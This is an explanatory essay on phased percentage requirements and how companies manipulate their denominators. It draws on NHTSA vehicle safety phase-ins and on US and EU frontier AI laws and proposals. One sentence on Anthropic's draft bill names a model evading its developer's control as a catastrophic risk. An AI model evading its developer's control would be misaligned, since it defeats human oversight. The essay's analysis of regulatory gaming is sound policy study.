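# Phased percentage requirements in frontier AI rules and the manipulation of their denominators

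## Phased requirements and how frontier AI laws are staged now

A phased percentage requirement, or phase-in, requires a rising share of a company's products or activity to meet a new standard, until all of it does. A typical schedule runs 25, 50, 75 and then 100 percent over four years. Regulators tend to use phase-ins when companies cannot change everything they make at once, because a single deadline would either come very late or stop part of the industry from selling.

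Suppose a country requires electric heaters to have a switch that turns them off when they tip over. A manufacturer that sells 400,000 heaters a year must fit the switch to 25 percent of them, or 100,000, in the first year. Each heater is a covered unit, and the 400,000 heaters are the base, the total against which the regulator measures the percentage. The number of heaters with the switch is the compliant count, and dividing it by the base gives the compliance share.

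Now suppose the company manages only 80,000, a share of 20 percent. It could build another 20,000, or it could relabel 80,000 of its old heaters as workshop equipment, which the rule doesn't count. Relabeling cuts the base to 320,000 and raises the share to exactly 25 percent, so the company complies without changing any of its heaters. This is denominator manipulation, which means changing the contents of the base, or the way of counting it, to raise the compliance share without a matching gain in safety. It may be entirely lawful.

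### What there is to count in AI

To write a phase-in for artificial intelligence, a government would first have to pick the covered unit, and AI has nothing as easy to count as a heater. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running data through the model and adjusting them repeatedly. Inference means using the trained model to produce an answer. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token.

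A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. The number of FLOP in a training run measures how much computation went into the model. Legal thresholds refer to this total, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), spells out the abbreviation as operations per second, which is a measure of a machine's speed. In current US state laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

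### Four ways of staging a duty

The simplest way to stage a duty is to set a date from which it applies to everything within the law's scope. Staging by company size puts heavier duties on firms above a threshold, usually of revenue or spending, so a firm takes on those duties as it grows. A legislature can also temporarily exempt products already on the market, so that the new standard applies to new products first. The remaining option is to stage the duty by percentage.

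Dates, size tests and exemptions determine whether a given product must comply on a given day. A percentage requirement instead lets the company choose which of its units comply first, so until the final year only the total can be in breach, not any single unit. This freedom makes a phase-in attractive, since a company can start with whatever is cheapest to convert, but it is also why the base of the percentage matters so much.

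The alternatives can also be gamed. A developer could release a model the week before a start date, book revenue in a separate company, or keep updating an exempt old model. But it has limited chances to do these things, whereas its compliance share changes with every unit it sells, relabels or withdraws.

### The laws already enacted

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 and combines a start date with a size test. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation group METR, describes two tiers. Any developer that has trained a model at the 10^26 level, or has begun to, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that also had gross revenue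 above $500 million in the previous calendar year must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The developer must then follow its framework, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen consider it much like the California law, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and allows 72 hours for incident reports, where California generally allows 15 days. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will implement the act.

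Illinois has also staged its law, SB 315, by duty. Disclosure duties start in 2027, and the duties to have a framework and an independent audit start in 2028. The mandatory audit sets Illinois apart from California and New York. According to CSIS, both states required outside evaluation in some version of their bills but made it optional before the end. The later date in Illinois gives developers and auditors an extra year to prepare. Starting with the easier duties partly serves the purpose of a phase-in, but the law is still staged by date, so a covered developer must meet each duty in full once it takes effect.

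The European Union's AI Act applies its safety requirements to a company that has used at least 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The EU can also designate smaller models that it considers a systemic risk. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission began enforcing them in August 2026. Between those dates, companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the act, were supposed to follow the code.

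The EU act also contains a temporary exemption for existing products. Under its Article 111, providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line. California's framework duty has no such carve-out. Of everything in current frontier AI law, the European exemption comes closest to a phase-in. Imagine a developer with four models on the EU market in late 2025, three of them released before the August date. One model in four had to comply at once, and by August 2027 all four must. On paper this looks like a schedule of 25 and then 100 percent. The difference is that nobody set 25 percent as a target, and the developer could not have got an old model excused, or a new one, by releasing a few more small ones. Each model's release date fixes its position. (This does put weight on the question of when an updated model counts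 as a new one.)

### The federal proposals

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, but the heads of the largest AI companies had signed an accord with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external auditors. Several bills and drafts were competing to replace or add to the accord.

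The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in July. It began as part of a 269-page discussion draft that the two split into 11 bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) and the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

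| Tier | Who falls into it | Main duties | When they start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Model report: before or at deployment. Incident reports: through a channel due within 180 days of enactment |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Framework, yearly independent compliance audit, registration | One year after enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later |
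| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation | One year after the government licenses the first such organisation with capacity, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later |

The House bill relies on dates and size, and its size test is more carefully drafted than California's. The test counts a developer together with its affiliates over a rolling three-year window, and is recalculated on the first day of every month. A company therefore could not easily drop a tier by having one low year or by moving its spending to a sister company. A percentage rule would need similar protection against manipulation of its base.

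The bill's heaviest duty also depends on an event rather than a calendar date. If no organisation ever qualified for a licence, the countdown for very large developers would never start. The official in charge may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but the bill gives no power to lower them. A company can still grow into the scope of the law, but if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation, the official could not lower the computing threshold to cover those models.

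The bill may not survive in this form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The July version would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations for catastrophic AI risks, and the official summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of this kind of statute. The reworked version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Trahan's version probably has the better chance in the House.

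Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been circulating its own draft bill. Reuters reported on 16 October, citing Politico, that the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, and a federal judge in Washington would have to order the suspension. Independent evaluators would review developers periodically and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The draft is a legislative version of a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeded $1 billion, according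 to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts.

The "or" matters for a laboratory that trains a frontier model, spends $2 billion a year and sells nothing. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because spending alone is enough. The House bill would leave it in the lowest tier, because the large tier requires revenue as well as spending, and California's stricter tier would not cover it either. Size tests therefore have a small version of the base problem, since the choice of what to measure determines which developers are covered.

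Senate negotiators were working on a different approach. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions and to send in government auditors. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

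Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made a much harsher proposal in late September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would halt the development of systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, so its timing also depends on an event. On 19 November, two House Democrats and a House Republican announced the outline of another bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

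### No rising percentage so far

None of the enacted laws described here requires a developer to bring a rising percentage of its models, computation or output up to a standard. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such duty in any of the bill's nine sections. The evidence is weaker for the Anthropic and Senate drafts, which are known mainly through press accounts that mention no percentage but include little about timetables of any kind. Trahan's revision and the November outline could still change this.

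The absence is not very surprising, because most duties in the present laws concern documents and procedures, such as publishing a framework, reporting an incident or hiring an auditor. One framework can cover all of a company's frontier models on the day it appears, so phasing it in by percentage would make little sense. A phase-in is useful when a rule requires changes to the product itself, or to the machines behind it, that take years to make. The Senate's duty of care loosely resembles such a rule.

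US vehicle regulators have required safety equipment in a rising percentage of vehicles when manufacturers could not redesign every model at once. In AI, US export controls already use a ratio, limiting the computing capacity of certain chips sold to China to a proportion of what the seller ships to American customers. Neither rule is a phase-in for frontier AI, but together they make one easy enough to imagine.

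Percentages may never suit frontier models. A developer has only a handful of them, so its compliance share would move in large jumps, and if a single unsafe model can cause a catastrophe, the safety of the others would offer little protection. This objection seems strong for models but weaker for hardware. A hypothetical rule might require tamper-resistant security on every server that runs a frontier model. Companies own many such servers and could not replace them all by one date, so a legislature might phase in the requirement at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. It would then have to choose between a percentage of the servers, of the operations they perform and of the tokens they produce, and the same company could pass on one measure and fail on another.

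## How a vehicle safety phase-in is built

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has phased in many standards. NHTSA's *Removing Obsolete Directives From Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2025) proposes deleting the reporting rules for eleven expired phase-ins, including those for air bags, rear seat belts, tyres, roof strength and rear visibility. A newer phase-in, from May 2026, rises in steps from 25 to 50, 75 and 100 percent.

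Event data recorders store what a vehicle was doing just before a crash, such as its speed and whether the driver was braking. Under a 2006 standard, a recorder keeps the last five seconds, with two readings a second. NHTSA found that five seconds was often too short to explain crashes at intersections or those where a car left the road. In December 2024 it therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds with ten readings a second, so a recorder must store about 200 readings of the car's speed instead of about 10.

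The 2024 rule had a single start date, 1 September 2027, for every new vehicle with a recorder. Three organisations petitioned against it: the trade group Auto Innovators, the engineering body SAE International and Fiat Chrysler's US company. In response, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) moved the start back by a year and replaced the single date with this schedule:

| Vehicles built | Share that must have the upgraded recorder |
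|---|---|
| September 2028 to August 2029 | 25 percent |
| September 2029 to August 2030 | 50 percent |
| September 2030 to August 2031 | 75 percent |
| From September 2031 | 100 percent |
| From September 2032, by small-volume and limited-line manufacturers | 100 percent |
| From September 2033, if built in stages or altered | 100 percent |

A small-volume manufacturer makes fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year for the US market. A limited-line manufacturer sells three or fewer carlines there, a carline being a family of models such as the Porsche 911. Some vehicles are built in stages, such as an ambulance that one company builds on another's chassis. The ambulance builder can hardly comply before the chassis maker does, which is presumably why it has the latest date. All these companies go from no requirement to 100 percent on a single date, with no phase-in.

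### Assigning and tracking the vehicles

The percentage applies to each manufacturer separately, but companies often build vehicles together, so the regulation needs an attribution rule that assigns each shared vehicle to exactly one of them. An imported vehicle counts as the importer's. If several companies build a vehicle in the United States and one of them also markets it, the vehicle counts as that company's. Without such a rule, two companies could both claim the same compliant vehicle, or each could leave a non-compliant one to the other.

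Companies can override these defaults with a written contract, as long as it assigns the vehicle to one of its actual manufacturers and they report the contract to NHTSA. This can let a company meet its requirement without anyone upgrading more vehicles. Suppose company A builds 300,000 vehicles on its own in the first year and upgrades 60,000 of them, or 20 percent. Company B builds 200,000 on its own and upgrades 60,000, or 30 percent. Together they also build 40,000 upgraded vehicles, which B markets. By default these count towards B's total, although B doesn't need them, and A misses the 25 percent requirement. If a contract assigns them to A instead, A has 100,000 compliant vehicles out of 340,000, or 29 percent, and both companies pass. NHTSA would know about the arrangement, because A's report must name the parties, give the number of vehicles and explain how the contract affects the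 result.

The rule also requires a manufacturer to identify its upgraded vehicles on request by make, model and unique vehicle identification number (VIN). Once it has designated a vehicle as compliant, it can't withdraw the designation. NHTSA doesn't explain this restriction, but it is fairly clearly useful in the early years, when a company may well upgrade more vehicles than it has to. Without it, the company could claim that any upgraded vehicles that failed an inspection were never part of its 25 percent.

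Within 60 days of the end of each production year (September to August), the manufacturer must report how many of its vehicles with recorders met the new requirements and how many did not. It must also state whether it complied and on what basis, and name the official who prepared the report. The last of the four reports covers the first year at 100 percent. Manufacturers must keep the VINs behind their figures until the end of 2033, so an inspector can trace a total back to individual vehicles.

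NHTSA has used much the same template for two decades. Part 585 of the federal transport regulations, *Phase-in Reporting Requirements*, contains a version for each phased standard, usually with the same 60-day deadline, VIN records and irrevocable designation. For the recorder rule, NHTSA expects reporting to take each of 22 manufacturers only an hour per year, at a total cost of about $1,274, because their production systems already hold nearly all of the data.

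The agency has not committed to publishing the results, though. Michael Ravnitzky, a member of the public, asked for anonymised totals, and NHTSA replied that it wasn't certain the benefits would justify the work. Unless it publishes the data, outsiders will have no official figures to check a company's compliance share against.

### The savings and the objections

NHTSA estimates that the new timetable will save the industry between $35.54 million and $89.82 million from 2027 to 2030, in 2024 dollars and before discounting. It attributes the savings mainly to avoiding "mid-cycle" redesigns, meaning hardware changes to a model partway through its production life.

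Judging by the yearly figures, the estimate seems to come from a simpler calculation. The one-year delay saves $14.21 million to $35.93 million, one full year's cost of the 2024 rule after inflation. The next three years save 75, 50 and 25 percent of that amount, the same as the shares of vehicles that won't need the upgrade yet. (The upper figure for 2028 is $1 million too low to fit, but the stated total only adds up if that figure is a misprint.) So the estimate covers upgrades that companies can postpone, with no visible allowance for the redesigns they avoid.

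If mid-cycle redesigns are as expensive as manufacturers claim, the true savings are larger. But NHTSA puts the cost of the upgrade at $0.87 per vehicle where new software is enough and $2.20 where the recorder needs new hardware. Those costs alone do not seem to explain why the industry needed until 2031.

The better argument is about engineering time. MEMA, which represents vehicle suppliers, told NHTSA that longer recordings take longer to save and may need larger capacitors to keep the recorder powered if a crash cuts off the electricity. Larger capacitors can affect the circuit board, its housing and the space for it in the vehicle, and manufacturers might then have to repeat crash tests. Suppliers finish the software 18 months before production starts. Manufacturers redesign their models at different times, so under a rising percentage they can add the new recorder to each model when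 they redesign it. With a single early date, they would have to reopen the designs of all the models not yet due for a redesign at once.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed both the extra year and the phase-in. It argued that more than 99 percent of vehicles already had recorders, and that the upgrade required minimal software changes and a small amount of memory. Advocates considered recorder data essential for understanding crashes, which killed nearly 41,000 people on US roads in 2023. It also pointed out that full compliance in 2031 would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set for writing the rule. NHTSA answered that Congress had set no date for compliance, which is true but doesn't really address the complaint.

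MEMA's account of the hardware is more detailed than Advocates', and NHTSA accepted it. But the agency's cost range runs from software changes alone to full hardware upgrades, which suggests that it didn't know how many vehicles would need new parts. It also had no estimate of how many lives better recordings would save, since they help only indirectly, through later designs and regulations. The agency was therefore weighing a saving in dollars against a loss of safety benefits that it couldn't measure.

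### Why only vehicles with a recorder count

NHTSA's regulation sets requirements for the recorders that manufacturers choose to install, but doesn't require them to install any. The phase-in percentages likewise apply only to a manufacturer's production of vehicles with recorders, not to its whole fleet. Auto Innovators asked NHTSA to make this explicit in the footnotes that contain the schedule. The agency did so and explained that the proposal had already meant the same thing.

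While nearly every vehicle has a recorder, counting only vehicles with recorders gives almost the same base as counting all vehicles. The two bases differ more if a manufacturer starts switching recorders off. Suppose a company builds 600,000 vehicles in the second year, all with recorders, and has upgraded 240,000 of them, so its compliance share is 40 percent when it needs 50. It could upgrade another 60,000 vehicles, or it could disable the old recorders in 120,000 vehicles, which would shrink the base to 480,000 and raise the share to exactly 50 percent. Disabling them would leave investigators with less data than if the company had done nothing, because an old recorder still captures five seconds.

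In its petition, Auto Innovators said that manufacturers couldn't meet the 2027 date without extensive redesign costs, and that where a redesign wasn't feasible they could disable the recorder until the new design was ready. NHTSA then used this as a reason for the phase-in. It argued that requiring immediate compliance might lead some manufacturers to disable recorders, and that researchers would then get no crash data from those vehicles for as long as they stayed on the road.

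The statement came from a trade group that was asking for more time, and it describes something manufacturers could do, not something they had done. It is still plausible that a company would disable recorders in a model that can't be fitted with the new hardware until its next redesign, as Auto Innovators described. Hardly any company would do it to save money on parts, because upgrading 60,000 vehicles at $2.20 each would cost $132,000.

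The phase-in gives companies less reason to disable recorders at first, because a company can leave the old ones in 75 percent of its vehicles. The incentive returns whenever a company is about to miss a target, and again in September 2031 for any model that still lacks the upgrade. NHTSA discusses the danger only as a result of the earlier deadline and doesn't consider whether a company might disable recorders to meet a percentage. The rule also doesn't require a company to report how many vehicles it built without a working recorder, a figure that would reveal the tactic.

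NHTSA could have measured the percentage against all light vehicles. A vehicle without a recorder would then have counted as non-compliant, so the company would have gained nothing by disabling a recorder. But this would have made recorders compulsory by 2031, a much bigger step than changing how long they record.

### Which years' production

The recorder rule is less clear about the base period, the span of time over which a manufacturer counts its base. According to the footnotes with the schedule, 25 percent of the vehicles with recorders built in the first year must comply, which points to that year's production. (Read literally, the footnotes end each year "before August 31" and so leave out one day, which is surely a slip.)

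The rule's section on counting has instructions for working out a manufacturer's "average annual production", but nothing in the schedule uses an average. The reporting section, under the heading "Basis for phase-in production goals", calls for the number of vehicles with recorders in each of the three previous production years or, if the manufacturer prefers, in the year that has just ended. It gives no purpose for the three-year figures. A company could argue from these provisions that it may measure its 25 percent against the average of the earlier years, which would help it if production had grown, but the footnotes support the opposite reading.

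NHTSA most likely carried the wording over from older standards. The one for electronic stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, shows how to write the choice clearly. Under NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014), the number of complying vehicles in the first year had to be at least 55 percent of either the manufacturer's average annual production over the previous three years or its production in that year, whichever the manufacturer chose. The standard gave the exact dates for both periods and repeated them for each step.

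Part 585 contains several other versions of this choice:

| Standard | What the manufacturer reports as its base |
|---|---|
| Stability control | Each of the three previous years, or the current year |
| Advanced air bags | The current year and the two before it, or the current year alone |
| Head restraints | An average over three years that include the current one, or the current year alone |
| Fuel systems | Each of the three previous years, or the previous year alone |
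| Event data recorders (2026) | Each of the three previous years, or the year that has just ended |

NHTSA's *Appendix A-1 of FMVSS No. 208 Phase-in Reporting Requirements* (2025) shows that a recent phase-in of newer child seats for air bag tests, covering the production year ending in August 2026, also offered this option. The first recorder reports aren't due until October 2029, so NHTSA has time to settle the question.

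The stability control standard was also stricter. It required 55, 75 and 95 percent of vehicles to comply over three years from September 2008, and then every vehicle. According to NHTSA's *Motor vehicle safety standards*, a follow-up notice, the agency had originally proposed 30, 60 and 90 percent. NHTSA (2007) expected 71 percent of light vehicles to have the system even without a rule, which probably made a fast schedule easier to defend. It estimated that the rule itself would prevent 1,547 to 2,534 deaths a year once all light vehicles had stability control.

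Some manufacturers still needed help to meet the faster schedule, so NHTSA allowed carry-forward credits. A company could count vehicles built as early as June 2007 towards a later target, but only once each. The recorder rule allows early compliance but contains no such credits. The stability control percentage was calculated over all the light vehicles that the standard covered, so a car without the system stayed in the denominator as non-compliant, whereas disabling a recorder takes the vehicle out of the count.

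### Air bags and a lower first step

Early air bags could kill or seriously injure small children and small adults who were too close when the bags inflated. In May 2000 NHTSA required advanced air bags, which either switch off when a young child is in the seat or inflate more gently. The schedule required 35 percent of new vehicles to comply from September 2003, 65 percent from September 2004 and 100 percent from September 2005. Manufacturers could use credits for vehicles that had complied early even in the 100 percent year, so every new vehicle had to comply only from September 2006.

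Toyota, DaimlerChrysler and the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, asked for an easier start. NHTSA (2002) proposed cutting the first step from 35 to 20 percent, and the agency made the cut final at the end of January 2003, seven months before the phase-in began. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2003), NHTSA cited the technical difficulties and two suppliers' decisions to drop their plans to sell devices that switch off the passenger air bag. It did not want to force companies to install technology they hadn't fully tested.

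Some companies did not need the relief. General Motors said it could have met the original 35 percent, and it was already putting a passenger-sensing system into nearly 1.6 million vehicles from the 2003 model year. The supplier Delphi had the capacity for either schedule. Another supplier, Elesys, accepted the cut but warned that further delay would penalise companies that had invested to meet the timetable. The Alliance and DaimlerChrysler wanted a first step of 10 percent, and DaimlerChrysler also wanted 40 percent instead of 65 in the second year. NHTSA refused both requests because neither came with evidence that a bigger cut was necessary.

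The agency estimated the harm a slower phase-in could cause. It estimated that if all vehicles from one model year had the technology for switching off air bags, 93 deaths and 151 serious injuries would be prevented over the vehicles' lives. Cutting the requirement by 15 percentage points could therefore mean 15 percent of those totals, or about 14 more deaths and 23 more serious injuries, over the 20 to 25 years that the 2004 vehicles stayed in use.

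The calculation assumes that every manufacturer would do exactly the minimum under either schedule. General Motors evidently wouldn't have, so the real loss was probably smaller. The calculation also leaves out the harm a hurried design might have done, such as switching off the air bag in front of an adult. Still, it equates each percentage point with roughly one life per model year, and the recorder rule has no comparable estimate.

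### Porsche and the problem of few models

Porsche sold two carlines in the United States, the Boxster and the 911, and planned to add the Cayenne for the 2004 model year. Under the 2000 rule, a company with no more than two carlines could skip the first year of the phase-in if all of its vehicles complied in the second. Adding the Cayenne would have made Porsche ineligible for this option, so in August 2002 it petitioned NHTSA to change the rule.

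NHTSA answered in May 2003, in a second rule with the same title, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2003). It accepted that a percentage requirement is harsher on a company with few carlines. If a company has two carlines that sell equally well and makes one of them comply, it has certified about 50 percent of its vehicles, while larger manufacturers need to certify only 20 percent. The company could in theory put the new air bags in only some of the cars in that line, but it would still have to design and test the system for the line.

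The table shows the lowest share that meets each requirement if a company converts whole carlines and all of them sell equally well.

| Required share | Two carlines | Three carlines | Ten carlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 33 percent | 20 percent |
| 65 percent | 100 percent | 67 percent | 70 percent |
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

Porsche thought its real problem was its size. It made about 56,000 cars worldwide in 2001, and said suppliers of air bag technology weren't interested in such a small customer. Companies smaller than Porsche were exempt or could count their cars as part of a parent company's fleet, while BMW, the next larger independent manufacturer, sold almost a million. Porsche therefore suggested a new category for independent companies that made no more than 100,000 vehicles a year.

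NHTSA rejected this because it would have raised the limit for small manufacturers up to 20-fold. It also observed that suppliers lacked interest partly because Porsche was unwilling to give them financial and design support. NHTSA instead widened the limited-line category to three carlines and exempted companies in it from the first two years of the phase-in. All their production had to comply in the third year, with no credit for vehicles that complied early. A company that wanted to use early credits could follow the ordinary schedule.

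The exemption was generous to Porsche. As the table shows, a company with three equally popular carlines can meet the 65 percent step almost exactly by making two of them comply. The need to convert whole carlines therefore justifies some relief in the first year but very little in the second. Sales are never quite equal, and a company with one dominant carline would have a harder time. NHTSA did not separately estimate how many additional deaths the exemption would cause.

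Porsche then had trouble with the 100 percent requirement as well. NHTSA lowered it to 95 percent for the production year beginning in September 2005 in an interim rule, *Motor vehicle safety standards*, citing the company's problems. The limit of three carlines has long outlasted the air bag phase-in. The 2026 recorder rule still uses it to define limited-line manufacturers, which now get a year more than large manufacturers to reach 100 percent.

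## The arithmetic of a percentage requirement

Call the number of compliant units C and the number of non-compliant units N. The base is then C + N, and the compliance share is C/(C + N). If the rule requires a share r, the company needs r(C + N) compliant units. Its shortfall D is the number it still lacks:

D = r(C + N) − C

A company with 40 compliant units out of 100 is 10 short of a 50 percent requirement. It can close the gap in several ways, which involve very different numbers of units.

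### What each move does to the share

Real conversion makes a non-compliant unit compliant. The base stays the same, so the company has to convert exactly D units.

Withholding w non-compliant units changes the share to C/(C + N − w), which reaches r when w = D/r. Reclassifying units has the same arithmetic, but the units stay in use. Padding with p new compliant units changes the share to (C + p)/(C + N + p), which reaches r when p = D/(1 − r). The table shows how many units each move requires per unit of shortfall.

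| Required share | Convert | Withhold or reclassify | Pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 percent | 1 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 1 | Impossible |

This is why the heater manufacturer had to relabel 80,000 heaters to avoid fitting 20,000 switches. As the requirement rises, reclassification takes fewer units and padding takes more. If the cost per unit stayed the same, a regulator should expect padding early in a schedule and withholding or reclassification towards the end. But costs differ, and relabelling four heaters may well be cheaper than fitting one switch.

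A multiplier counts each compliant unit m times, and its effect depends on whether the extra units also enter the base. If they don't, the share is mC/(C + N), where C is the number of compliant units and N is the number of noncompliant units. With double counting (m = 2), a company then meets a 50 percent requirement when 25 percent of its units comply, and a 100 percent requirement when half do. If the extra units do enter the base, the share is mC/(mC + N). With double counting, the company then needs a third of its units to comply to meet the 50 percent requirement, and all of them to meet the 100 percent requirement.

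Shifting the period replaces the current base with an older one. A company that has doubled its output since then can meet a 25 percent requirement by making 12.5 percent of its current units comply, while a company whose output has shrunk would need more than 25 percent to comply. Companies can also change which units fall within the period, for instance by selling non-compliant stock before the first counting day. A carry-forward credit adds to C in a later year but not to that year's base.

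Receiving compliant units from another company has the same effect as padding, and giving non-compliant units to another company has the same effect as withholding. In the earlier vehicle example, company A was 15,000 vehicles short of 25 percent. It would have needed 20,000 of the 40,000 shared vehicles, because each added vehicle also raises the requirement by a quarter of a vehicle. Transfers don't change the industry's total, so they can bring every company up to the required share only if the companies together already meet it. This limit disappears if a company can give its non-compliant units to an exempt firm.

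### One developer and three bases

A hypothetical developer has four models. Its frontier model, F, does not comply with a new safety standard, but its mid-sized model, M, and its two small models, S1 and S2, do.

| | Complies | Daily output (trillion tokens) | Daily compute (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | No | 2 | 60 |
| M | Yes | 3 | 25 |
| S1 | Yes | 3 | 10 |
| S2 | Yes | 2 | 5 |
| Compliance share | 75 percent of models | 80 percent | 40 percent |

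This developer would meet a 50 percent requirement measured by number of models or by output, but not one measured by compute. F produces a fifth of the tokens but uses three fifths of the compute, because each of its tokens takes 12 times as much computation as one from S2.

Suppose the rule counts compute, so the developer is 10 units short. If the standard applies to the servers, the developer can secure enough of them to cover 10 of F's 60 units. If the standard applies to the model itself, the developer can't fix only a sixth of F. It would have to fix the whole model, which would raise the developer's compliant share from 40 to 100 percent at once.

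Padding is easier. S2 uses 2.5 units of compute per trillion tokens, so another 10 trillion tokens a day would add 25 compliant units and raise the share to 65/125, or 52 percent. Eight trillion would be just enough. Nobody would have to want the extra output. The developer could have S2 summarise old company records all night while F continued to serve the same customers with the same defects.

Alternatively, the developer could exclude half of F's compute as internal research, again without changing F. That would leave 40 compliant units in a base of 70, or 57 percent. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in this kind of accounting create loopholes. They are writing about laws with fixed thresholds, but a percentage rule would need the same definitions every year.

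The developer could also meet the requirement through multipliers or transfers. If the rule doubled S1 and S2 in the compliant count only, the share would be 55/100 and the developer would pass. If the rule doubled them in the base as well, the share would be 55/115, or 48 percent, and the developer would fail. The developer could also transfer F to a sister company, after which everything it still owned would comply.

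At the 75 percent step the shortfall grows to 35 units. To meet the requirement by padding, the developer would need another 140 units of compute, or 56 trillion S2 tokens a day, which is more than five times its present output. Reclassification would still work if the developer could relabel 47 of F's 60 units. Stopping every form of padding would therefore solve only the easier part of the regulator's problem.

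### Flexibility, strategy and false reports

The formula gives 57 percent whether the developer is using an option that the legislature intended, working around the rule or lying. If the law counts only computation that serves customers, and F really does spend half of its compute on the developer's own experiments, leaving that half out is lawful flexibility, a choice the rule offers. Using credits is usually lawful flexibility too. *Tradable performance standards in the transportation sector* (Yeh, Burtraw and colleagues, 2021) lists buying other producers' surplus credits and using saved ones among the typical ways to comply.

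Suppose that F spends all its compute on customers, and the developer gets half of them to sign up for a "research partnership". F answers the same questions as before, but its work for those customers now fits the law's definition of research. This strategic response may be lawful, and it raises the compliance share without making anything safer. If the developer instead records paid customer traffic as experiments without any partnership, it is filing a false report.

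An auditor with access to F's logs could catch the false report but could do little about the partnership unless the legislature changed the definition. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell flexibility from strategy, since ten trillion extra S2 tokens might be padding or might reflect real demand for a cheap model. Asking whether safety improved along with the share makes more sense than trying to prove a motive.

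Customers may not object to a strategic response either. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) studied carmakers in the European Union that gamed official emission ratings to comply with carbon rules. In their simulations, buyers gained on balance, even when the ratings fooled them, because the carmakers passed on part of the savings in lower prices, while the pollution affected everyone. If an unsafe AI model mainly endangers people who don't use it, its customers would also have little reason to complain.

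Courty and Marschke, in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied a large government organisation where agents chose how to report their results to maximise their awards. They found that this strategic reporting damaged the organisation's true goal.

### A tax and a subsidy in one rule

Economists have worked out the incentives of ratio rules mainly in energy policy. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) analysed the low carbon fuel standard, which limits the average carbon emissions per unit of energy in the fuel a company sells. A company can lower its average by selling less petrol or more ethanol, and they show that doing both is most profitable.

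Let λ be the amount a company would pay to reduce its shortfall by one unit. Under the shortfall formula, an extra non-compliant unit raises the required number of compliant units by r, so it costs the company rλ. An extra compliant unit also raises the requirement by r, but it counts as one unit towards it, so it is worth (1 − r)λ. The rule therefore works like a tax on non-compliant units and a subsidy for compliant ones, although the government neither collects nor pays anything.

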